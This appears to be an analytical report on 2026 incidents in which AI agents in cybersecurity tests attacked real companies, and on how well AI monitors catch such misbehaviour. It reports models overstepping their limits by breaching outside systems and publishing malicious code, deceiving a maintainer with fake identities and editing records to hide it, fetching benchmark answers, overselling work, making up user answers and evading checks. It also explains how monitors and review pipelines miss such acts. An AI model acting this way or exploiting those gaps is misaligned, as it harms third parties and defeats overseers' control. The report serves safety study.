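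OpenAI has also not published the false-alarm rate behind the claim. ExploitGym is a hard setting for a monitor because the agents are assigned to hack, and the monitor has to distinguish attacks on the permitted target from attacks on anything else. Suppose 20,000 agents stayed within the rules and the monitor wrongly paged staff for 0.5% of them. The security team would receive 100 false pages from one set of tests and could easily miss a real one among them.

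The claim about the timing of a page is still plausible because the agents misbehaved early and openly. Whether a page would have prevented the breach depends on what the staff did next. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, they had an alert and a correct explanation, but the test continued. A page on July 9 would have helped only if the new rule had already been in force and the responders could have stopped the runs within about a day.

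## What do the other breaches of 2026 have in common?

OpenAI said that in the Hugging Face case, models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them from the internet". In most of the other breaches made public in 2026, the models did not have to circumvent such controls because someone had left the connection open, by mistake or on purpose.

The cases in the table below all arose in cybersecurity tests. The usual format is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a flag, much as in ExploitGym. In the cases with detailed accounts, testers had switched off the models' hacking filters, as OpenAI had, and had no monitor that could stop a run as soon as it went wrong. Often the model also could not finish its task within the rules, or thought it could not.

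| Model and tester | Internet connection | How the case came to light | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in a test by Irregular | Open by mistake | Anthropic's review in July | Copied credentials and user data from a real company and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5, in a test by Irregular | Open by mistake | Anthropic's review in July | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database |
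| Unreleased Anthropic research model, in a test by Irregular | Open by mistake | Anthropic's review in July | Broke into one company's system and downloaded files |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in a test by Irregular | Open by mistake | Anthropic found it in August, seven months later | Took administrator access to an outside system and read one person's personal information |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by the UK AI Security Institute | Open on purpose | The institute's network alarm, three days after the activity began | Tried to deceive people and plant malicious code, with no resulting harm found |
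| OpenAI models, in a test by Irregular | Open by mistake | Irregular found it, and OpenAI disclosed it on August 4 | Broke into a real website |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, in a test by Irregular | Open by mistake | Meta confirmed it on August 5 | Reportedly changed a company's internal systems |
| Google's Gemini, in a test by Irregular | Open by mistake | Google learned of it at the end of July, about two months later | Entered three companies' systems, reportedly without retrieving information |
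| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, tested by Frontier Security | Open by mistake | Frontier Security noticed it | None known; the model fetched the test's answers |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases. Anthropic added the fourth on September 9, in a much longer assessment of why its models behaved as they did. Less public information is available about the Meta and Google cases. Reuters (2026) reported Meta's confirmation that its model had hacked another company, but the detail about changed systems comes from an unnamed source quoted by Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. The claim that Gemini took nothing also comes from a press account, relayed by Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

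### Misconfiguration, open access and break-out

Irregular is a security company that builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers. Its tests were involved in the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison (2026). When four developers hire the same tester, a mistake it repeats in setting up tests can connect all of their models to the internet, even though outside testing is supposed to add a safeguard.

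Some of those involved may not have regarded the open connection as a mistake. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a source who said the sandboxes had internet access to make the results realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Anthropic also blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. It had told Claude in its prompts that there was no internet access, so Anthropic, at least, believed the environment was closed.

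The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately opened the connection so that agents could download tools. AISI concedes in its *Incident Report* that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The agents used the connection, as they were permitted to, but attacked third parties over it. They never tried to break out of their sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

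The distinction between misconfiguration and break-out matters mainly because the remedies differ. A check before the test would have found Irregular's open connection in minutes, but not the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service. An open connection also provides little evidence about how secure the sandbox is, since a model that can already get online has no need to break out.

In July, Anthropic used the difference to argue that its cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. That distinction is less clear than Anthropic suggested, because both models had to look for a way online, although neither exploited a new flaw. According to the September assessment, Mythos 5 used credentials it had found inside the exercise, and the research model went through the machines it was supposed to attack.

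A model can misuse an open connection without breaking into anything. While the US startup Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3 on defensive skills, the model found that it could reach GitHub, a code-sharing site, and downloaded the benchmark's answers (The Next Web, 2026). *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes the resulting dispute over whether to blame the model or the configuration. Both contributed. Kimi K3 happened to find the answers in a public file, whereas the models in capture-the-flag exercises were looking for something to break into.

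### How long the breaches went unnoticed

Anthropic did not begin its review until July 23, after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all hacking tests that day and by July 24 had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Automatic security systems at PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, but this did not alert Anthropic.

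Google's models entered the three companies in May. Google learned of the breaches at the end of July and decided it did not need to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them in September, when the press reported them. Withholding this kind of information hurts other developers, because one company's disclosure can lead another to find its own breaches, as Anthropic's review shows.

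AISI was much faster. On the morning of July 28, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. The alarm came from general network monitoring because nothing was monitoring the test itself, and by then the activity had been going on for three days.

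In that time, an agent running on Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

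One of AISI's agents also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. This resembles the message boards in OpenAI's systems, except that AISI's agents used a public website. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers traced OpenAI's agents in September to sites beyond the wiki mentioned earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher.

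### What Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs can tell

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. This figure is the share of searched runs in which Anthropic found an incident, not the chance that a test goes wrong.

The search was incomplete because the AI agents Anthropic relied on to find the relevant records quickly missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, and the January incident was among them. Anthropic then ran the wider search of 481 million transcripts, which included training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. An undiscovered case that severe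 is now less likely, though Claude could have misjudged a transcript, and the count excludes less severe cases.

The rate of attacks on real systems should also be calculated only from runs in which the model had both an open connection and a reason to look beyond its target. If, purely for illustration, only 600 runs met both conditions, the six runs with attacks would be 1% of them, more than 200 times the rate across all runs. The six runs are not independent either, because in four of them the model was attempting the same exercise and attacked the same company.

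AISI's figures illustrate how much depends on the set-up. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of its 122 runs (8%). Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted failed attempts, which Anthropic's three incidents do not include, and its agents sometimes built on one another's work. Even so, nobody could have predicted a rate of 21% from a rate of one in 23,500.

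The review provides even less information about risk outside such tests, where models have their filters on and nobody has told them to attack anything. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. However, it built simulated software and data-engineering tasks that a model could not complete without crossing a sandbox boundary, and Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs. Such attempts are therefore not confined to hacking exercises.

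### What the models did when the target looked real

Anthropic studied three of its four incidents by replaying them. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, sometimes after changing the evidence it saw, and recorded what it did next.

Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the site and the company's name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In replays, it acted against the site 69% of the time, and a record showing that the business was years old barely changed this (67%). A notice forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read content without changing anything. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The model mostly complied when it was refused permission, but it almost never asked whether it had permission.

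Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described the systems as real for about 1% of its actions. In replays of the point where it committed to publishing the malicious package, stronger evidence that the target was real made the model far more likely to write that it might be. It still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before.

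Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet reliably stopped that plan, and in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. A reminder to stay within the task worked 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A rule given at the start of a session that lasts many hours may therefore have little effect by the end.

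Only the research model stopped. Its target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. After breaking into one system, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models was the only one to stop. But in replays that started from the moment of recognition, that model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which makes the original stop look more like luck. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945^10, or about 43%. If it tends to make the same decision each time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which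 is closer to the truth.

Both this model and the early Opus 4.6 were more likely to abandon the task than to question the target. When researchers gave the research model a command for ending a broken exercise without penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Opus 4.6 had such a command in January. After accidentally making its own target unreachable, it tried to give up eight times, but the command failed because of another configuration error, and the model went on to attack an outside system. A working exit command is a simple safeguard, and in that case it would probably have prevented the breach.

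A model's judgement is a weak last barrier, partly because the mistake that breaks the outer barrier can also mislead the model. Claude had been told that anything it reached was simulated, and the mistake that left the connection open made this false. The model also makes the judgement with the same reasoning it is using to try to finish the task. A company that loses its records is harmed just as much if the model sincerely believed they were fake.

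Anthropic's July account relied heavily on what Claude said it believed. In September, the company wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims. Its tools for reading a model's internal activity gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. These tools can produce false explanations, and the company treats the result as inconclusive. AISI also cannot yet say when its agents understood that they were acting on real people.

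### Anthropic's changes and their effect

On August 31, Anthropic acknowledged that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most of this work resumed with new protections:

- The blocking classifier described earlier also acts when a model unexpectedly gets online. A modified version runs in higher-risk training, designed so that models are not rewarded for evading it.
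- High-risk internal tests moved to stronger sandboxes, which Anthropic's unreleased models try to break so that staff can repair the weaknesses.
- Outside testers must state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed. They should write "You should not access the internet", which remains a valid instruction if the connection turns out to be open, and avoid "You do not have internet access", which becomes false.
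- Testers should monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

A scan of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking through Anthropic's sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. It found several configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. So the mistake behind the July disclosures was not unique to Irregular.

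The evidence on the new monitors comes from running them on the old incidents. Anthropic reports that the blocking classifier catches the behaviour "reliably", but doesn't give a rate. Part of the offline monitoring flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as unreal. It flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed. It would have caught the other two incidents, although in the research model's case probably only because the model itself pointed out the harm.

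As with OpenAI's monitor, success on incidents that the company had already studied is weak evidence of success on new ones. The filters on Anthropic's public models would also have blocked all three incidents, but testers cannot use these filters because they start blocking as soon as the instructions for a hacking exercise appear.

Newer models also behave better, at least in simulation. In a recreated capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in a normal test. The newer models acted harmfully only after concluding, correctly, that the environment was fake. This makes the result hard to interpret, because a model that does no harm when it recognises that its environment is real would still be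 dangerous if it were as bad at recognising this as Mythos 5 was.

Training may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic had excluded some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure from Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Employees also found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now considers the exclusion a mistake. A test version trained with a broader set of such exercises reasoned with much less bias about whether its actions were acceptable.

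By September 9, METR had signed an agreement to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. It does not appear to have published its findings yet. Two later METR publications about Anthropic are separate from this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's August risk report, and METR's November assessment is about the speed of AI research. So far, the account of why Claude misbehaved is mostly Anthropic's own, though the company has released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can examine it.

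### The report of tens of thousands of incidents

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on September 26, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The definition of an incident is very broad and covers any case in which a model "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic", such as getting round a guardrail, setting up a message board or trying to avoid a monitor. It includes failed attempts and some tests in which the company was trying to provoke misbehaviour. The figure comes from unnamed sources, who said that most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

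A total like the Axios figure grows with the amount of testing. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not solve any other way. A million such runs would produce 15,000 incidents without affecting anyone outside the company. The Axios figure is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding of only four serious cases in 481 million transcripts, which used a very different threshold.

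The larger number should still be taken seriously because some of the incidents happened in the real world rather than in tests. Mills described them as comparable in severity to those OpenAI had disclosed that week, which included agents putting 53 images from ChatGPT users online and a breach of an Australian government website. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards and better alignment.

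## How well do monitors perform when tested?

Real harmful sessions are scarce, so most published results on monitors come from synthetic attacks or from agents that researchers told to misbehave. In most of Anthropic's tests of this kind, its monitors flagged 72% to 100% of the transcripts. Those figures cover only the first stage of monitoring, and the few results on real misbehaviour are less reassuring.

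### Agents with a hidden side task

METR built SHUSHCAST, a prototype test of how well monitors catch an agent that is secretly working on a side task. Each agent gets a main task, such as looking up how many votes were cast in an election, and a side task, such as installing a software package with a known security flaw. It has to finish the side task without alerting a monitor, which knows only about the main task. The monitor reads the transcript and estimates the probability that the agent was doing something besides the main task. METR set the flagging threshold so that each monitor wrongly flagged 5% of the runs in which the agent did only its main task.

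The monitors caught an average of 52% of the runs in which GPT-5 completed the side task when they could not see its reasoning, and 80% when they could. The difference was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 72% against 78%, possibly because METR had only summaries of its reasoning. METR corrected all four figures in July 2026. It had earlier reported a gap of more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5, so older accounts of the study overstate how much seeing the reasoning helped.

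Monitors caught agents more often when the monitor was more capable, and less often when the agent was. METR measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. When the monitor could not see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's predicted fairly well how often the agent succeeded unnoticed. This matters when a company uses an older model to monitor a newer one. In April, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to monitor Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as far ahead of its earlier models in autonomous research and engineering. However, Anthropic's monitors do read the agent's reasoning. METR had less data on monitors that could do so and found no such simple pattern for them.

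SHUSHCAST is small, with six main tasks and nine side tasks. About six runs determined each threshold, and in the worst cases the margin of error spanned around 50 percentage points. The averages also include monitors as weak as GPT-3.5 Turbo. At OpenAI's request, only OpenAI models read GPT-5's full reasoning, so the 52% and the 80% may come from different sets of monitors.

The catch rates in this test are probably higher than they would be in real use, because nobody had trained the agents to hide and most of them behaved very suspiciously. The test also allowed a generous 5% false alarm rate, which would produce 500,000 false alarms on 10 million harmless sessions. A company that could not review that many would have to raise the threshold for flagging a session and would miss more side tasks.

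### Misbehaviour in 8,600 real sessions

In 2026, researchers counted two kinds of misbehaviour in 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, taken from the public SWE-chat dataset and from their own work. Overselling is when the agent makes its work look more complete or better tested than it is. Monitor evasion is when it weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, for example by merging unapproved code. They found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

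In one of the severe cases, the agent was supposed to interview the user, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen blank answers. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as final. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions against a long written rubric, and GPT-5.6 Sol challenged the severe findings. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers tuned this process to avoid false accusations and found it hard to detect agents that mislead by omission. However, one user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for an agent to break. Many other sessions had no review to evade. The models also did different kinds of work for different people, so the data cannot show which model behaves best.

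The study measures how often agents misbehave, but it does not give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many cases the judge missed. It shows that some misbehaviour is common enough to be useful for testing. In the earlier example, one session in 100,000 was seriously harmful, and fewer than 1% of the monitor's alarms were real. If 1.9% of sessions were harmful, about 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be real, and a company would soon have hundreds of confirmed cases to study.

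A monitor that does well on such cases could still miss deliberate sabotage. The agents in these sessions mostly skipped checks because they thought a change was too minor to need them, and they often gave that reason openly.

### Anthropic's synthetic attacks

Anthropic tested both of its offline monitors for its April risk report. The one that reads only the agent's reasoning and chosen action flagged 96% of transcripts that Anthropic had picked for their stealth from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent secretly attempts a harmful side task. It flagged 72% of single steps written by a model that researchers had told to play a misaligned character. In some of the steps it missed, the character considered a harmful action and then rejected it.

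For the monitor that also reads the prompt, Anthropic compared an early version with one that reasons before it answers.

| Test material | Early version flagged | April version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Attacks written by staff in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| SHADE-Arena attempts in which the agent reasoned at length | 94% | 97% |
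| 69 successful side tasks by Mythos Preview in Minimal-LinuxBench | 70% | 93% |
| 20 transcripts from MonitorBench Hard | 90% | 87% |
| Real internal transcripts of reckless or risky behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

The April version also flagged 1% of ordinary internal traffic, up from 0.3%, so some of the improvement may have come from flagging more transcripts overall. Both monitors caught far fewer transcripts on harder versions of MonitorBench. Several of the samples are also tiny. The last row, the only one made up of real misbehaviour, shows the April version's lowest result, but a single transcript changes that figure by 14 percentage points.

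In one test, monitoring caught a behaviour that Anthropic's pre-release alignment audit missed. The company had trained a model to put bugs into code, but only after the model had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal this behaviour in its reasoning, however, and concealment would have made it harder for the monitor to detect.

Outside testers have found weaknesses in companies' monitoring, including one that defeated Anthropic's prompt-reading monitor almost every time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, argues that such weaknesses would have been very hard for models of that period to exploit, because a model would have had to work out its plan in writing, and a monitor reading that plan would have caught it almost immediately.

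Anthropic also ran one small test of what happens after a monitor flags a transcript. Staff mixed the five attacks from the internal exercise into a day of real traffic, and the second stage, which filters the flags, passed four of the five attacks on to a researcher. With only five transcripts, that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic did not run the same test for its other monitor, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring how many real attacks they now discard. It also did not test the whole pipeline with transcripts designed to get past every stage.

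### Would a harmful model act more than once?

Anthropic expects monitoring to work better than the detection rate for a single session suggests, because a model that tried to cause harm would probably try repeatedly and the company would need to catch it only once. Anthropic assumes that an AI system has *n* good opportunities to cause harm and acts on each with an independent probability *p*. The chance that it acts exactly once is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, and even then is only about 37% for large *n*. In the other 63% of cases, the system either never acts or acts at least twice.

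The 63% is less reassuring than it looks because it includes the roughly 37% of cases in which the system never acts, so there is nothing to catch. When the system does act, it acts only once about 58% of the time (0.37 ÷ 0.63). The argument becomes much stronger if the system acts more often. With an average of three attempts, only 16% of cases with any attempt would have just one.

Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to tune its behaviour so precisely, which is reasonable for the models it has studied. The argument also applies only to harm the company can reverse, since a single irreversible act would be enough to do the damage. Anthropic also excludes sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, because a monitor can't easily distinguish it from a genuine failure.

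### METR's reviews of the risk reports

METR has read unredacted versions of several Anthropic risk reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but warned that Anthropic's conclusions about the reliability of monitoring might be overconfident. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR largely accepted this, but pointed out that a model may not need to write out any reasoning to act on a simple harmful intention.

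METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak. In particular, it was uncertain that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected models to recognise artificial scenarios, and a model's good behaviour when it knows it is being tested is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. METR said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

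Anthropic told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments with Opus 4.6 had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to complete side tasks unnoticed. This led METR to be slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in the other experiments. Anthropic later used SHADE-Arena transcripts to test its monitors but has not said whether the same problems affected those results.

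These reviews assess Anthropic's reasoning and do not provide an independent catch rate. They also vary in scope. The review METR (2026) published in May covered only the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, so it does not amount to approval of the company's monitoring.

### Do synthetic attacks resemble real ones?

The April monitor flagged every synthetic transcript of dangerous or scheming behaviour. But when Anthropic later ran part of its offline monitoring on Mythos 5's real attack, described earlier, the monitoring flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the monitoring may have changed in between, but the transcripts also differed. A model playing a misaligned character has harmful intentions that its reasoning may reveal, whereas Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Testing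 only on deliberate attackers cannot show whether a monitor will flag an agent that has convinced itself it is doing no harm.

Synthetic attacks can also be harder to catch than real ones. METR told its SHUSHCAST agents to avoid alerting the monitor, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their plans openly. A monitor's catch rate on synthetic attacks may therefore be higher or lower than its rate on real ones, and the only way to find out is to compare the two.

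Few real incidents are available for testing monitors. Anthropic's wide search in August found all four known incidents again, but staff knew what they were looking for. A stricter approach would withhold some incidents from a monitor's developers until the final test. Even that would show little about how well the monitor detects other kinds of harm, because there are only four incidents and all came from cybersecurity tests.

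In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", mainly because of what Mythos 5 did in the UK AI Security Institute's test. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company acknowledged that its own arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The increase was a sensible precaution because those arguments depend partly on monitors catching misbehaviour, and the evidence that they do is largely synthetic.

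### Agreement with employee reports

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, drawn from real sessions. According to GovAI, OpenAI's monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. A monitor should at least catch the problems that employees notice, but GovAI objects that the result means little if they notice only obvious misbehaviour.

Suppose agents complete 100 harmful sessions, 40 of them obvious and 60 subtle. Employees report 30 of the obvious ones. The monitor flags all 40 obvious sessions and 12 of the subtle ones. It flags every session that employees reported, but only 52% of all the harmful sessions.

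Agreement with employees' reports would be a fair estimate of the catch rate if employees were as likely to notice subtle cases as obvious ones, because their reports would then be a random sample of all harmful sessions. With few reports, the estimate would still be imprecise. A monitor that flagged all of 30 randomly chosen harmful sessions could still be missing almost 10% of harmful sessions overall.

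Anthropic's result of five out of seven comes from a similar comparison, since people or other systems had often found those transcripts independently of the monitoring pipeline. The result is lower than OpenAI's perfect agreement, but the sample is too small to show that Anthropic's monitor is worse, and the seven cases may have been harder.

### From a flag to a catch

GovAI argues that outsiders cannot judge from published results how well a company's offline monitoring works as a whole. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but a later filter can discard a flagged transcript, and a reviewer can dismiss it. The losses add up. Here is an example with invented rates, starting from 1,000 harmful sessions:

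- Monitoring covers 99.9% of sessions, which leaves 999.
- The monitor flags 80% of those, or about 799.
- Later filters keep 70% of the flagged sessions, or about 559.
- Reviewers escalate 90% of what they see, or about 503.

The company catches about 50% of the harmful sessions, well below the monitors' flag rate of 80%. Improving the filters would help more than improving the monitors. Increasing the filters' rate from 70% to 95% would raise the share caught to about 68%, while increasing the flag rate from 80% to 95% would raise it to about 60%.

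GovAI makes five recommendations, and Anthropic's reports already go some way towards meeting them.

| GovAI's recommendation | What Anthropic has published |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs monitored in each type of deployment | Sampling rates for several types of internal traffic |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review | Four of five, for one of its two monitors |
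| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | No figure in the April report |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Dates for individual incidents, but no measured delay for synthetic attacks |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks a company might face | Results on several kinds of attack, with little evidence of how realistic they are |

GovAI is therefore not quite right to say that Anthropic reports nothing about how many attacks reach human review. But the test used only five transcripts, so it barely affects the argument. An outsider still could not fill in the example's four rates for any company.

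In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar criticised the company for taking roughly three months to notice an incident from April. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's earlier reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Inserting a synthetic attack into live traffic could measure detection delay without waiting for a real incident.

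The main argument against publishing more is that a model or an attacker could learn from it. Anthropic keeps some known weaknesses out of its public reports so that they do not end up in future training data, and it admits that its safeguards "rely to a significant extent on security by obscurity". This risk is a good reason to withhold methods, but most of GovAI's recommendations involve publishing only rates, which show how often monitoring fails but not how it fails. Coverage by type of deployment is more sensitive, because a model could use it to learn where monitoring is thinnest, but Anthropic already publishes much of that information.

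### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the broader question of whether agents inside an AI company could have set up a rogue deployment. METR defines this as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full chains of thought, and information about how they used and monitored agents.

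METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to the *Progress Report*, the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

On means, the evidence showed that agents could complete some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, when the results were easy to check, but were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term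 power.

METR reported that the companies' monitoring had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. It also found that the most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so monitors that read this reasoning were likely to work. METR based this on the models' design, how they performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and experiments on how misleading their reasoning could be.

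METR reached its conclusion by judging many kinds of evidence, and did not calculate a probability or a catch rate for any company. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, which could redact or anonymise their own information. Readers therefore learn that some of the monitoring was weaker, but cannot tell which companies used it.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026. The July attack on Hugging Face gave some indication of how hard a determined shutdown can be, although it was not a rogue deployment by METR's definition because OpenAI had started the agents itself. OpenAI took hours to begin stopping the runs and later found a copy of the research model that it had missed.

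## Why do monitors miss misbehaviour?

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A company can fix some causes of missed misbehaviour by recording more sessions, hiring more reviewers and giving them the authority to stop a run. Other causes lie in the models and may get worse as models improve.

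*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how the ability to oversee AI might change. By December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) had found in tests of new models that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

### Work that nobody records or reads

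Monitors miss misbehaviour in sessions they never receive. In July, OpenAI was monitoring most of its coding agents, but not the tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) tried to estimate what share of agents' work the company monitored before July 21, and found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system.

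A monitor may also receive a session with an important part missing. OpenAI gives outside users only summaries of its models' reasoning. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, up to 80% of these summaries were missing from long simulated hacking sessions. A tester who relied on them would have had little to read except the agent's actions.

Incomplete coverage is probably the easiest cause to fix. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now monitors all of Astra's tool use, whether staff or customers are using the model, and paused internal work that did not comply with its new safeguards. But coverage stays complete only if agents cannot start unmonitored work. An agent that manages computing clusters might be able to run another model without a monitor. A company could prevent this by making its clusters refuse to run any model that is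 not connected to a monitor, and by ensuring that agents cannot change that rule.

### Alarms that people see and misjudge

Most alarms are false, so a reviewer who dismisses every one will usually be right. A reviewer can also mistake an explanation for an agent's behaviour for permission to behave that way. On June 27, OpenAI's responders knew that the agents scanning the company's internal network were taking a hacking test, but the test did not permit the agents to attack that network.

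Software can make a similar mistake before a person sees the alarm. OpenAI's monitoring assigns each problem a priority and pages the security team only for the highest. When researchers instructed Astra to sabotage reconstructed copies of OpenAI's internal services, it sometimes avoided triggering a highest-priority alert. A test may count a low-priority flag as a detection, but that flag could come too late to help in an emergency.

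More staff and firmer rules can help. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, responders no longer have to prove an alarm is serious before they pause a run. A company can also mix synthetic attacks into the reviewers' ordinary work, which gives them practice with realistic cases and shows how many they dismiss. But the number of reviewers has to keep up with the number of agents. If agent traffic doubles and the team stays the same size, reviewers must either spend half as much time on each alarm or check a smaller share of the alarms.

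### Review that comes after the damage

A monitor that catches every harmful act is of limited use if it catches them after they are complete. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, but the package still ran on 15 outside systems. Blocking review can prevent such harm if the company knows in advance which actions it cannot reverse. Publishing software is an obvious example. Giving another agent a password is a less obvious one, because the company can change the password but cannot undo the harm if the agent has already used it to copy private data.

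Offline monitoring can still prevent irreversible harm if it catches the preparations. In July, agents first got online more than three days before they obtained data from Hugging Face, which left plenty of time to stop them. Faster agents would leave less time. If a company needs three hours to notice and stop a run, it would be too late to stop a later model that could do the same work in two hours, even with an equally accurate monitor.

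### Records that an agent can alter

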